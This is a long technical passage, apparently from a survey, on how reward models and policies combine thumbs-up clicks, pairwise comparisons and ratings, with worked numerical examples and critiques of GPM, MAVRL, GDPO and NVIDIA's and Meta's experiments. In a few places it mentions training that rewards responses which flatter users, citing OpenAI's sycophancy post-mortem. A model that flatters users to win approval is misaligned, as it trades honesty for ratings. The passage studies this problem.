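Suppose a response satisfies 800 of 1,000 users. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 5% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the log contains 8 thumbs-ups and 10 thumbs-downs. Recorded approval is 44%, although 80% of users were satisfied. This bias is fairly harmless if the click rates are the same for every response. It then lowers each response's log-odds of approval by log(0.05/0.01), or 1.61, so the differences in log-odds between responses don't change. A threshold like the one in BCO could in principle offset the shift.

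Click rates that vary between responses are a bigger problem. Suppose another response also satisfies 80% of its users, but on a casual topic where satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click. Its recorded approval is 80%, so training would treat it as much better than the first response. Training could also overrate an answer if users click thumbs-up more readily when it agrees with them. Users who click often also influence training more than those who rarely click, even if their tastes are atypical.

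Giving thumbs-ups more weight, as KTO allows, changes the overall balance but cannot correct a bias that differs between responses. The clicks alone don't reveal the bias because they don't record what the silent users thought. A developer could estimate the bias by asking a random sample of users for a verdict, provided that most of them answer. A deployed thumbs signal has misled training, as a later section describes.

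### Is the order of responses enough?

The unreliability of ratings is a reason to rely on comparisons alone, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons leave out necessary information. A developer has to choose one model for all prompts, and improving responses to one prompt may make responses to another worse. To choose well, the developer needs to know which improvement matters more.

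The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose the first model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second writes more elegantly on the other. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, so they would supply identical comparisons, but one cares more about the medical error and the other about style. An algorithm given only such comparisons, however many, must therefore choose the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

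The theorem treats each comparison as fixed, whereas Bradley–Terry estimates the size of the gap between two responses from how often people disagree about them. Whitfill and Slocum reply that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, and that people may reject a typo as unanimously as a dangerous medical error.

They therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. To put the annotators on a common scale, they propose dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. The training loss, called CDPO, is the squared error

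L_CDPO = [r̂(y₂) − r̂(y₁) − w]²

where w is the amount the annotator would pay to replace y₁ with y₂. This is the same kind of loss as REBEL's, with human payments in place of a reward model's scores.

In a small test, annotators gave both kinds of label for three prompts and then chose between two complete models that differed only on those prompts. Optimising the mix of the two models with CDPO favoured the model the annotator chose in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The same annotator supplied the payments and the final choice, so the test supports comparing the sizes of one person's payments. It doesn't test whether five dollars means the same to different people.

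In the realistic test, Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real labels. CDPO matched the annotators' preferences on 51.6% of held-out pairs and DPO on 51.1%. When each pair was weighted by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed only in style. On ArenaHard, CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO 3.8%, which is a large relative gain, though both results are weak. These results suggest that magnitudes shift training towards the differences people care about, even if they barely change how many pairs the model gets right.

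Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of a single pair, and allows the gaps to have any distribution across different pairs. Whitfill and Slocum make another mistake in the argument against it when they conclude that the model's assumption fails because the payments do not follow a logistic distribution.

The usual objection to collecting magnitudes is that people and models are bad at giving numbers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that some gave even rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response strictly higher only 50.1% of the time, largely because of ties. Stated payments avoid some of these problems because annotators still compare two responses and money is a familiar scale. However,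 the annotators did not actually spend any money.

The argument also supports ordinary ratings less than it might seem to. Whitfill and Slocum reject standard rating scales because a score of 5 does not mean five times as good as a score of 1. Their argument requires measuring how much better one response is than another, on a scale that means the same thing for every prompt. It does not require measuring how good the responses to a prompt are overall, because adding the same constant to all their scores does not change which model is best. Yet this overall level is the main information that a thumbs-up or a single rating adds to comparisons.

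### Preferences that go in circles

Some sets of comparisons cannot come from any scalar reward, however carefully people use their scales. In the circle from the discussion of PRO, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. Each preference implies a reward gap of 1.39, so the three gaps around the circle add up to 4.16. Gaps between fixed rewards must cancel around a circle:

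(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Bradley–Terry's best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Preferences that go in circles are called intransitive, and ratings cannot represent them because numbers can always be ordered.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single reward with a list of numbers for each response. In the simplest version of their General Preference Model (GPM), each response has two numbers, (a, b), and the log-odds of preferring response i to response j are

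s(i over j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the score, as it should. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the reward. If b varies, each response's a and b can be drawn as an arrow, and the score depends on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them. Three arrows of length 1.27, spaced 120 degrees apart, represent a cycle in which each response is preferred to the next with a score of 1.39. With enough numbers per response, the model can represent any consistent table of pairwise log-odds. It also processes each response only once, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process every pair.

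To test this, Zhang and colleagues built circular preferences from UltraFeedback's attributes. In one set, instruction-following beat honesty, honesty beat helpfulness, and helpfulness beat instruction-following. GPM predicted 100% of preferences correctly in all four sets, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any fixed ranking of three responses gets at most two of the three preferences in a circle right, so 62.9% is close to the maximum of 66.7%, although the researchers compare the Bradley–Terry scores to random guessing. The experiment confirms that GPM can learn circular preferences, but these were artificial.

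On ordinary preferences, GPM's benefit depends on the model and the measure. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, GPM's best average was 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues then used each kind of model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy over three rounds. In all four settings, GPM gave a higher final win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than Bradley–Terry, but a lower one after adjustment for length.

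Their policy training also reduces the circle to one score per response. It averages each response's log-odds of beating responses drawn from the current policy, and fits the policy's log-probabilities to that average. As with PRO, every response in the 80% circle scores zero if the policy writes A, B and C equally often. If the policy mostly writes A, then C gets a positive score because it beats A. A response's score therefore depends on what the policy currently writes, unlike a rating, which stays the same throughout training.

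One person's preferences seem to be rarely circular, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, between 0.10% and 4.47% of each specialist's sets of three comparisons were intransitive. When GPT-4o was the judge, Wang and colleagues found contradictions in 11.7% of sets of four responses, but most involved ties, such as A equal to B, B equal to C, and A better than C. A scalar reward can explain that pattern if the judge doesn't notice small differences in reward. Adding up the judge's probabilities for both orders of presentation reduced the rate to 2.8%.

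Pooling comparisons from several annotators can create a cycle of preferences that no single annotator holds. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A scalar reward could fit any one annotator's ratings but not the pooled comparisons.

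## Can one hidden reward explain all three labels?

Labels can conflict even when people agree about quality, as the lenient and strict raters' labels did in the last section. A statistical approach models the people as well as the responses. It assigns each response one hidden reward and uses a separate formula for each kind of label to describe how people turn that reward into a comparison, a click or a number. Fitting the formulas together estimates both the rewards and the labellers' habits.

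### A formula for each label

Comparisons keep the Bradley–Terry model, with an extra coefficient:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(b_pair · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

The coefficient b_pair measures how reliably people notice a difference in reward. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the better response. A thumbs-up involves only one response, so its formula compares the reward with a threshold τ, the level at which half of the users approve:

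P(thumbs-up for y) = σ(b_thumb · [r(x, y) − τ])

The simplest model of a rating s is a straight line plus a random error:

s = c + d · r(x, y) + error

The offset c and the scale d describe how people use the rating scale. The errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation ν. The joint log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the three formulas give to all the labels. Apart from a constant, it is the sum of these parts:

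Comparisons: Σ log σ(b_pair · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

Thumbs: Σ log σ(±b_thumb · [r(x, y) − τ]), with a plus for thumbs-up and a minus for thumbs-down

Ratings: −Σ {[s − c − d · r(x, y)]² / (2ν²) + log ν}

Training looks for the rewards and coefficients that make the total as large as possible.

The straight line fits the running example poorly. With b_pair at 1, the comparisons imply rewards of about 2.23, 0.85 and 0 for A, B and C. The best line through the three ratings then predicts ratings of 1.05, 0.61 and 0.34, but the actual ratings are 1, 0.75 and 0.25. The prediction for A is above the top of the scale.

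A model with ordered categories avoids this. It places cutpoints ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on along the reward axis, unevenly spaced if need be, like the rating thresholds in the last section, and assumes

P(rating in category k or lower) = σ(ψ_k − r(x, y))

A reliability coefficient can multiply the bracket, as in the other formulas. A five-point scale has four cutpoints, enough to fit any three ratings, so the model only becomes informative with many rated responses. With two categories there is one cutpoint, and the formula reduces to the one for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

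### What each label reveals about the reward

Labels cannot determine the unit or the zero of a hidden reward, however many are collected. Doubling every reward and τ while halving b_pair, b_thumb and d leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Developers can fix the unit by setting b_pair to 1 and the zero by setting τ to 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that comparisons alone also need such a convention.

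| Labels used alone | What they determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Gaps between responses to the same prompt | The level of each prompt |
| Thumbs | How far each response is from τ | Differences among responses that everybody approves of |
| Ratings | The order of responses, across prompts as well as within them | The reward at which people start to approve |

Comparisons give only the differences between rewards, and the threshold sets their level. Suppose that 60% of users approve of B, and that b_thumb is also 1. B's reward is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above the threshold. The comparisons place A 1.39 above B and C 0.85 below it, so A is at 1.79 and C at −0.44 relative to the threshold. The model therefore predicts 86% approval for A and 39% for C, although neither has any thumb labels. If only 10% of users approved of B, the same comparisons would put A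 at −0.81, and the model would predict 31% approval for A, the best answer available.

The best policy doesn't depend on this level, but the threshold τ still matters because it makes unpaired thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels usable. If τ is the same everywhere, a thumbs-up on one prompt and a thumbs-down on another are relative to the same threshold, and a reward model can learn what approved responses have in common.

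### Approval relative to expectations

The general form of this approach comes from robotics. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours being compared. When somebody switches a robot off, the options are switching it off and doing nothing. Each option stands for some behaviour of the robot, and the probability that a person chooses it is proportional to exp(b · reward of that behaviour). The paper combines several signals by multiplying their probabilities, and it allows each signal its own coefficient b.

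Their list includes approval, under the name "reward and punishment", but not numerical ratings. They interpret punishment as a choice of the behaviour the person expected over the one the robot produced. This gives the formula for thumbs, with the reward of the expected behaviour as the threshold. They chose this interpretation because earlier experiments found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations.

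If users of a chatbot do the same, a single τ is wrong. People expect a correct answer to a simple sum and may be pleased with a partial answer to a research question. A 60% approval rate then corresponds to a higher reward on the sum than on the research question. Letting τ vary freely by prompt would be more realistic, but thumbs and comparisons would then no longer determine the absolute level of the rewards, because raising τ and the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount would leave both kinds of label unchanged.

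The framework may also help with users who never click. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give also carries information about the reward, and they call this a meta-choice. Researchers could in principle treat silence in a chat log as another option. They would still have to work out what it means, because bored and satisfied users can both stay silent.

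### Noise estimates instead of hand-set weights

A developer who adds a comparison loss to a rating loss has to decide how much each should count. The joint likelihood sets this balance according to the noise in the ratings. It multiplies a rating's squared error by 1/(2ν²), where ν is the typical error, so the weight is 8 if ν is 0.25 and 2 if ν is 0.5. Ratings from careless people therefore count for less, and training can estimate ν from the data along with the other parameters.

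The estimate of ν can be badly wrong when the network is large. If the network memorises every rating, the errors and ν both shrink to zero, and the weight on ratings grows without limit. It is safer to estimate ν from repeated labels on the same response or from labels held out of training.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimated the noise separately for each type of feedback. In a calibration phase, people gave feedback as if they wanted to maximise a reward the researchers had chosen, so the researchers knew which answers were mistakes. In simulated grid worlds, calibrating with four such rewards and five pieces of feedback for each worked about as well as knowing the true noise level. Using a default coefficient of 1 worked much worse when the simulated person was very noisy.

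Overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. If someone mistakenly picks a response whose reward is 1 lower than the alternative's, the true rewards give that choice a probability of 27% with a coefficient of 1, but only 0.7% with a coefficient of 5. At the higher coefficient, a single mistake is therefore strong evidence against the true rewards. Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a lower coefficient when unsure.

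This kind of calibration is harder for language models. It would work for mathematics, where the researchers know which solutions are right, but poems have no known right answers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) uses a formula that doesn't need them. The formula multiplies the reward gap in each comparison by a coefficient specific to the crowdworker who made it. The paper estimates these coefficients and the rewards together. A worker who clicks at random should get a coefficient near zero.

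Estimating label noise does not correct a bias that the labels share. The likelihood treats label errors as independent given the reward, so a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can easily outweigh ten thousand comparisons. This weighting is right if the ratings are merely noisy, but if dissatisfied users click five times as often as satisfied ones, more ratings only make the model more confident in a wrong estimate of the reward.

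The remedy is to include the bias in the formula. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) fits one joint likelihood to GPT-4's comparisons and scores of language models on MT-Bench. The formula for scores includes each judge's severity, and the one for comparisons includes effects for position, length and family ties between judge and model. GPT-4 favoured models from its own provider by 0.41 in log-odds, which raises an even chance of winning to 60%.

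Even this likelihood contains a hand-set weight, ω. Katoch and colleagues raise the comparison part to the power ω and the score part to the power 1 − ω. They set ω to 0.5 and warn that the choice matters. At 0.5 the two powers are equal, so apart from the effect of regularisation, the best estimate is the same as under the plain joint likelihood. Their task is also much smaller than alignment, because they estimate a single ability for each model they evaluate, whereas a reward model has to score every response to every prompt.

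### MAVRL on simulated control tasks

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on a joint likelihood of four feedback types. It models comparisons with Bradley–Terry and ratings with the ordered-category model, using five categories. Demonstrations show an expert performing the task. Stop signals record when a supervisor would interrupt, which becomes more likely as mistakes accumulate.

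The network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each step, with the variance representing its uncertainty. Training samples rewards from this distribution, computes the probability of the feedback given those rewards, and adds a KL penalty for the distribution's deviation from a standard normal. Demonstrations and stops depend on an action's long-run consequences, so a second network estimates those, and another term in the objective keeps the two networks consistent.

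Baur and colleagues tested the method in three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks: swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). A program generated all the feedback from the true reward. They then trained a policy on each inferred reward and scored it on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. Each result below is the average of ten runs.

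| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Comparisons and ratings | Best single type | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 59.2 | 41.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Sparse grid | 80.0 | 58.8 | 82.3 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 | 60.4 | 90.0 | 78.3 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 56.6 | 73.3 | 115.7 | 93.5 |

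Combining comparisons with ratings worked better than using either alone on four of the six tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. But the combined runs also had more feedback. In the grids, for instance, they used 64 comparisons and 64 ratings, twice as many labels as the runs that used only one type.

An appendix reports a repeat of the experiment in which every combination of feedback types had the same total, 256 pieces of feedback in LunarLander and 64 in the other environments. The split among types was determined by a search.

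| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Comparisons and ratings | Best single type | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 59.0 | 61.6 | 64.9 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 70.0 | 64.7 | 58.8 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 74.5 | 59.2 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 98.3 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 56.6 | 41.2 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

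The advantage of combining comparisons and ratings almost disappears. The standard errors in the grids are often around 10 points, so the small leads there mean little. Baur and colleagues say that the gains persist with matched budgets, which is true of some pairs, such as demonstrations with ratings in the cliff grid (99.1). They also acknowledge that one informative type often beats a mixture in the grids. The first table is more relevant to a developer who already has several kinds of labels, since the alternative is to throw labels away. The second is a better guide to what to collect.

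The experiments support fitting one reward jointly more strongly than they support collecting many kinds of feedback. When Baur and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each type of feedback and averaged the results, the scores were 54.9 in the cliff grid, 47.3 in the trap grid and 59.9 in LunarLander, far below the joint model's. They attribute this to averaging rewards that are on different scales.

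*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found averaging unreliable. It simulated six types of feedback, including comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10, in ten environments. No type was best in all of them, and other types often matched or beat comparisons. The researchers then combined six separately trained reward models, either with a plain average or by giving more weight to models with more certain predictions. The combination matched the best single type on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse.

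### How much weight one demonstration gets

MAVRL removes the hand-set weights between feedback types, but its objective still determines how much each type counts. As Baur and colleagues write it, the objective averages the log-likelihood within each type and then adds the averages, which gives each type the same total weight however much feedback it contains. A full likelihood would sum the log-likelihoods of the individual labels, so 64 comparisons would count for more than a single comparison. The weights on the KL penalty and the consistency term also need tuning.

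A test with corrupted feedback suggests that this could matter. Baur and colleagues made one type of feedback almost random without changing the model's assumption that it was reliable. When the model was trained on all four types, corrupted comparisons lowered its cliff-grid score only from 100 to 90.3, and corrupted ratings did not lower it. A model trained only on the corrupted comparisons scored 46.9. Corrupted demonstrations cut the score with all four types to 38.1, even though the grids used just one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops.

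Equal weighting may be part of the reason, but a demonstration also contains many actions, each of which counts as evidence. The result fits Ghosal and colleagues' warning about overestimating reliability. In the other experiments, the model had the correct noise levels for comparisons and demonstrations, which nobody knows for real people.

### What carries over to language models

The control experiments show that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold. One true reward generated every label in them, so the three label types could be noisy but could not reflect different ideas of quality. Real comparisons and ratings may well reflect different ideas.

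The tasks also avoid the problem of levels. Every attempt to land the spacecraft takes place in the same environment, so people can compare any two attempts. A language model faces thousands of prompts, and people almost never compare responses to different prompts. Only thumbs and ratings link the prompts, and people may shift their threshold for a thumbs-up or their rating scale from one prompt to the next. MAVRL did not use thumbs, although its rating model would cover them if it had two categories.

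Scale is a smaller worry because the likelihood needs little more computation than ordinary reward modelling, although MAVRL's networks have two layers and were trained on a few hundred labels. Metz and colleagues list language models as future work, and Baur and colleagues list real human feedback.

### Losses that want different gaps

Without the extra coefficients, the parts of a joint objective can conflict. With only A and B from the example, the comparisons fit best at a reward gap of 1.39 and the ratings at a gap of 0.25. If c is 0 and d is 1, minimizing the sum of the average comparison loss and the two squared rating errors gives a gap of 0.44. The model then predicts that people prefer A 61% of the time, when the true rate is 80%, and it also gets the rating gap wrong. Lowering d to 0.18 removes the conflict, because a reward gap of 1.39 then predicts a rating gap of 0.25.

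Researchers who work on search engines ran into a subtler version. They want scores that put the best results first and that also predict how often users click. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, showed that two standard losses for these goals have different optima, even when both train on the same clicks. If P is the true click rate, the optimal scores are

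Regression loss: score = log(P / (1 − P))

Ranking loss: score = log P + a constant for the query

For results with click rates of 80% and 40%, the regression loss is lowest when their scores differ by 1.79, and the ranking loss is lowest when they differ by 0.69. Both losses put the results in the right order, but no set of scores minimises both.

The ranking loss compares exp(score) across all the results for a query. Bai and colleagues replaced exp(score) with σ(score), the predicted click rate. Correct predicted click rates then minimize both the ranking loss and the regression loss. On three public datasets, the new combination of losses ranked results slightly better than the old one and predicted relevance more accurately. On Yahoo's dataset, the ranking measure rose from 0.7008 to 0.7050 and the prediction loss fell from 0.4626 to 0.4187. They still chose the weight between the two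 losses by searching over many values.

On YouTube's search data, both combinations improved the ranking over a regression loss alone by similar amounts. The old combination lowered a measure of click prediction by 0.37%, and the new one raised it by 0.22%. YouTube adopted the new loss after clicks from search rose by 0.66% in a live test.

A Bradley–Terry model of comparisons and a logistic model of thumbs-up ratings do not have this conflict when people behave as the formulas assume. Suppose response A gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time and response B 40% of the time, independently, and when only one gets a thumbs-up, that response wins. A wins 86% of these cases, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry reward gap of 1.79. This equals the difference between the log-odds of the two approval rates. The choice of formula can prevent an artificial conflict, but it can't reconcile the labels if people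 judge accuracy in one task and style in the other.

Another way to avoid conflicting reward gaps is to learn only the order from ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) take one robot trajectory from each rating category, rank them by predicted reward, and penalise the squared difference between each rank and the human category. They use a smooth approximation to ranking so that the reward model can be trained on this loss. In the example, any rewards that put A above B and B above C have zero loss, including those with the gaps of 1.39 and 0.85 from the comparisons.

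The method needs no cutpoints. In a study where eight people each used between 4 and 12 categories, it trained better policies than an earlier rating method. But it was designed for ratings alone. Its guarantees assume ratings without errors, and it provides no noise estimate for setting its weight relative to a comparison loss.

### Replacing the hidden reward with the policy

Everything so far estimates a reward, whereas direct alignment trains the policy itself. Substituting the implicit reward for the hidden one means writing r(x, y) as r̂(y) + β log Z(x). The constant cancels from the comparisons, but it stays in the other two formulas:

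P(thumbs-up for y) = σ(b_thumb · [r̂(y) − (τ − β log Z(x))])

s = c + d · [r̂(y) + β log Z(x)] + error

The threshold τ, which all prompts share, becomes a threshold on the implicit reward that differs between prompts. With the ratings as rewards, β = 1 and τ = 0.5, this threshold is −0.31 on the example's first prompt and 0.23 on the second, where the reference model did worse.

The pieces of a joint objective already exist. The comparison part is DPO's loss. The thumbs part resembles BCO's loss, but with a separate threshold for each prompt. The rating part is close to DRO's loss, where the learned value V(x) plays the role of β log Z(x). Thumbs and ratings could share one network for V(x), so ratings would help locate the threshold for thumbs. But as with DRO and PIPA, a prompt's only thumbs label affects the policy only if the network has to follow a pattern across similar prompts.

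Estimating the noise also becomes harder. The comparison loss contains b_pair multiplied by β, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the loss unchanged. If training adjusts b_pair, the policy can fit the same preferences with a larger b_pair while staying close to the reference model, so β no longer controls how far the policy moves. Fixing b_pair at 1 prevents this. The noise in thumbs and ratings is then measured relative to the noise in comparisons.

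The alternative is to fit the hidden reward first and then train the policy on it with reinforcement learning, which doesn't need Z(x). This approach brings back the separate reward model that direct alignment was meant to remove, but it looks easier for mixed labels.

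## What happens when feedback types are combined in practice?

Developers can use several kinds of feedback without a single objective for all of them. They train a reward model on each type of label, or one reward model on several types, and then use reinforcement learning to move the policy towards responses with a high weighted total reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT this way. The reward signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI says their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

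Reinforcement learning doesn't need the partition function Z(x), so single-response labels pose no special problem at this stage, but choosing the weights is hard.

### What the group-relative advantage removes

Many developers now use GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the formula for the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training pushes response i up or down:

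Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the running example, the ratings of 1, 0.75 and 0.25 have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so the advantages of A, B and C are 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. Ratings of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 would produce the same advantages, as would 101, 100.75 and 100.25.

Subtracting the mean removes the reward level for each prompt, which is harmless when the policy has just produced the responses. It also lets developers use a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose level on each prompt is arbitrary, in the same way as a model that predicts ratings.

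Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, which can cause problems. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, only the sign of the reward difference remains, so a typo and a dangerous medical error would count equally. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt, but the advantages for a prompt with tiny gaps are still as large overall as those for a prompt with huge gaps. If all the responses have the same reward, every advantage is zero.

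### What normalisation cannot settle

When there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and then normalise the total. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that this leaves the relative weights of the rewards unchanged, so a reward with a large numerical range can dominate. Reward models use very different ranges. NVIDIA's best model in the next case produced scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, while a model that predicts the probability of a thumbs-up can only produce numbers between 0 and 1.

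*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass/fail tests, and one response fails both. Under GRPO, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both (using the sample standard deviation). Under GDPO, it gets 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both. GDPO then normalises the advantages across the batch, which keeps the overall size of the updates stable.

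Normalising the rewards separately puts them on a common scale, but they can still rank the same responses differently. Suppose a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings predicts 60% approval for response A, 90% for B and 30% for C, perhaps because B flatters the user.

| Advantage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
| Predicted thumbs | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
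| Sum, with a weight of 1 on thumbs | 1.07 | 1.49 | −2.56 |
| Sum, with a weight of 0.5 on thumbs | 1.07 | 0.88 | −1.95 |

Training favours B if the weight on thumbs is above about 0.65 and A if it is below. The formula does not determine which is right. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes a similar objection to GDPO, describing separate normalisation as a form of implicit weighting under which conflicting preferences still interfere with each other.

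One of Liu and colleagues' examples unintentionally shows the limit. Three responses have first rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and second rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so their totals are equal and GRPO provides no learning signal. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. But the second reward is 1 minus the first, so the two normalised values for each response are exact opposites and add up to zero. Unequal weights would produce non-zero advantages under either method.

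Separate normalisation also amplifies small differences that may be noise. A thumbs model that predicts 10%, 11% and 12% approval influences the update as much as one that predicts 10%, 50% and 90%.

In experiments, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to call software tools reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. A simpler fix, dropping the division by the standard deviation, gave 29.3%, and the model never learned the required output format.

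A second experiment suggests that lowering a reward's weight may have little effect on its priority in training. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to obtain. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Both rewards were automatic checks, so the weights failed to set priorities even without noise from human labels.

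### NVIDIA: ratings first, then comparisons

The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset is unusually suitable for testing combinations because the same annotators rated and compared the same responses. Wang and colleagues used it to train reward models based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The models trained on ratings predicted only helpfulness and were trained with squared error. For comparisons, they tried the standard Bradley–Terry loss and a scaled version that multiplies each pair's loss by the stated strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better".

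| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then pairs made from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then comparisons, scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Comparisons, then ratings | 92.2 |

Ratings and comparisons were about equally useful once the loss accounted for preference strength. Combining them helped a little. A second stage of training on pairs made from the same ratings added nothing (fourth row), so the gain seems to come from information that only the direct comparisons contain.

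The order of the training stages also mattered. Wang and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry scores can range from about −35 to 5, so a model that starts with Bradley–Terry training makes very large errors when it then has to predict ratings from 0 to 4.

The gain from combining feedback types is small and calls for caution. The team saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, so the benchmark was not an independent test. After the team removed 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, the combined model scored 93.3, only 0.3 points above the ratings-only model. The published model scored 94.1 because an extra step amplified the changes made in the second stage, by an amount the team also tuned.

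Wang and colleagues then used the 94.1 model to train the Llama policy with PPO and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their version of REINFORCE samples four responses to each prompt and subtracts the average reward of the other three from each response's reward. This removes differences in average reward between prompts without dividing by the standard deviation. They also trained policies directly with DPO.

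| Policy training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on pairs made from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| DPO on comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| PPO with the combined reward model | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE with the combined reward model | 57.6 | 85.0 |

REINFORCE scored far higher than the other methods, but this doesn't show that combining labels produced the improvement. PPO used the same reward model and gained much less. The DPO runs differed from REINFORCE both in using only one kind of label and in learning from a fixed set of responses. The two DPO runs are a cleaner comparison. The policy trained on direct comparisons scored 7.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.1 points higher on ArenaHard than the one trained on pairs made from ratings.

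*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) combines the two types in one reward model, ArmoRM. The model first learns to predict ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A second stage freezes these predictions and uses the Bradley–Terry loss to train a small layer that combines them into one score, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains. The model thus learns the weights on the ratings from comparisons, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

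*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the error in predicted ratings also lowers an upper bound on how badly a model misorders pairs, which is a theoretical reason to expect the two losses to help each other. But the bound applies to the order implied by the true ratings, which may differ from the order people choose when they see two responses together.

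### Meta: a reward for heart emojis

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) added binary feedback from real users to Meta's chatbot training. Meta AI users can react to a reply with a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction. The team trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get one, counting every reply without a heart as negative.

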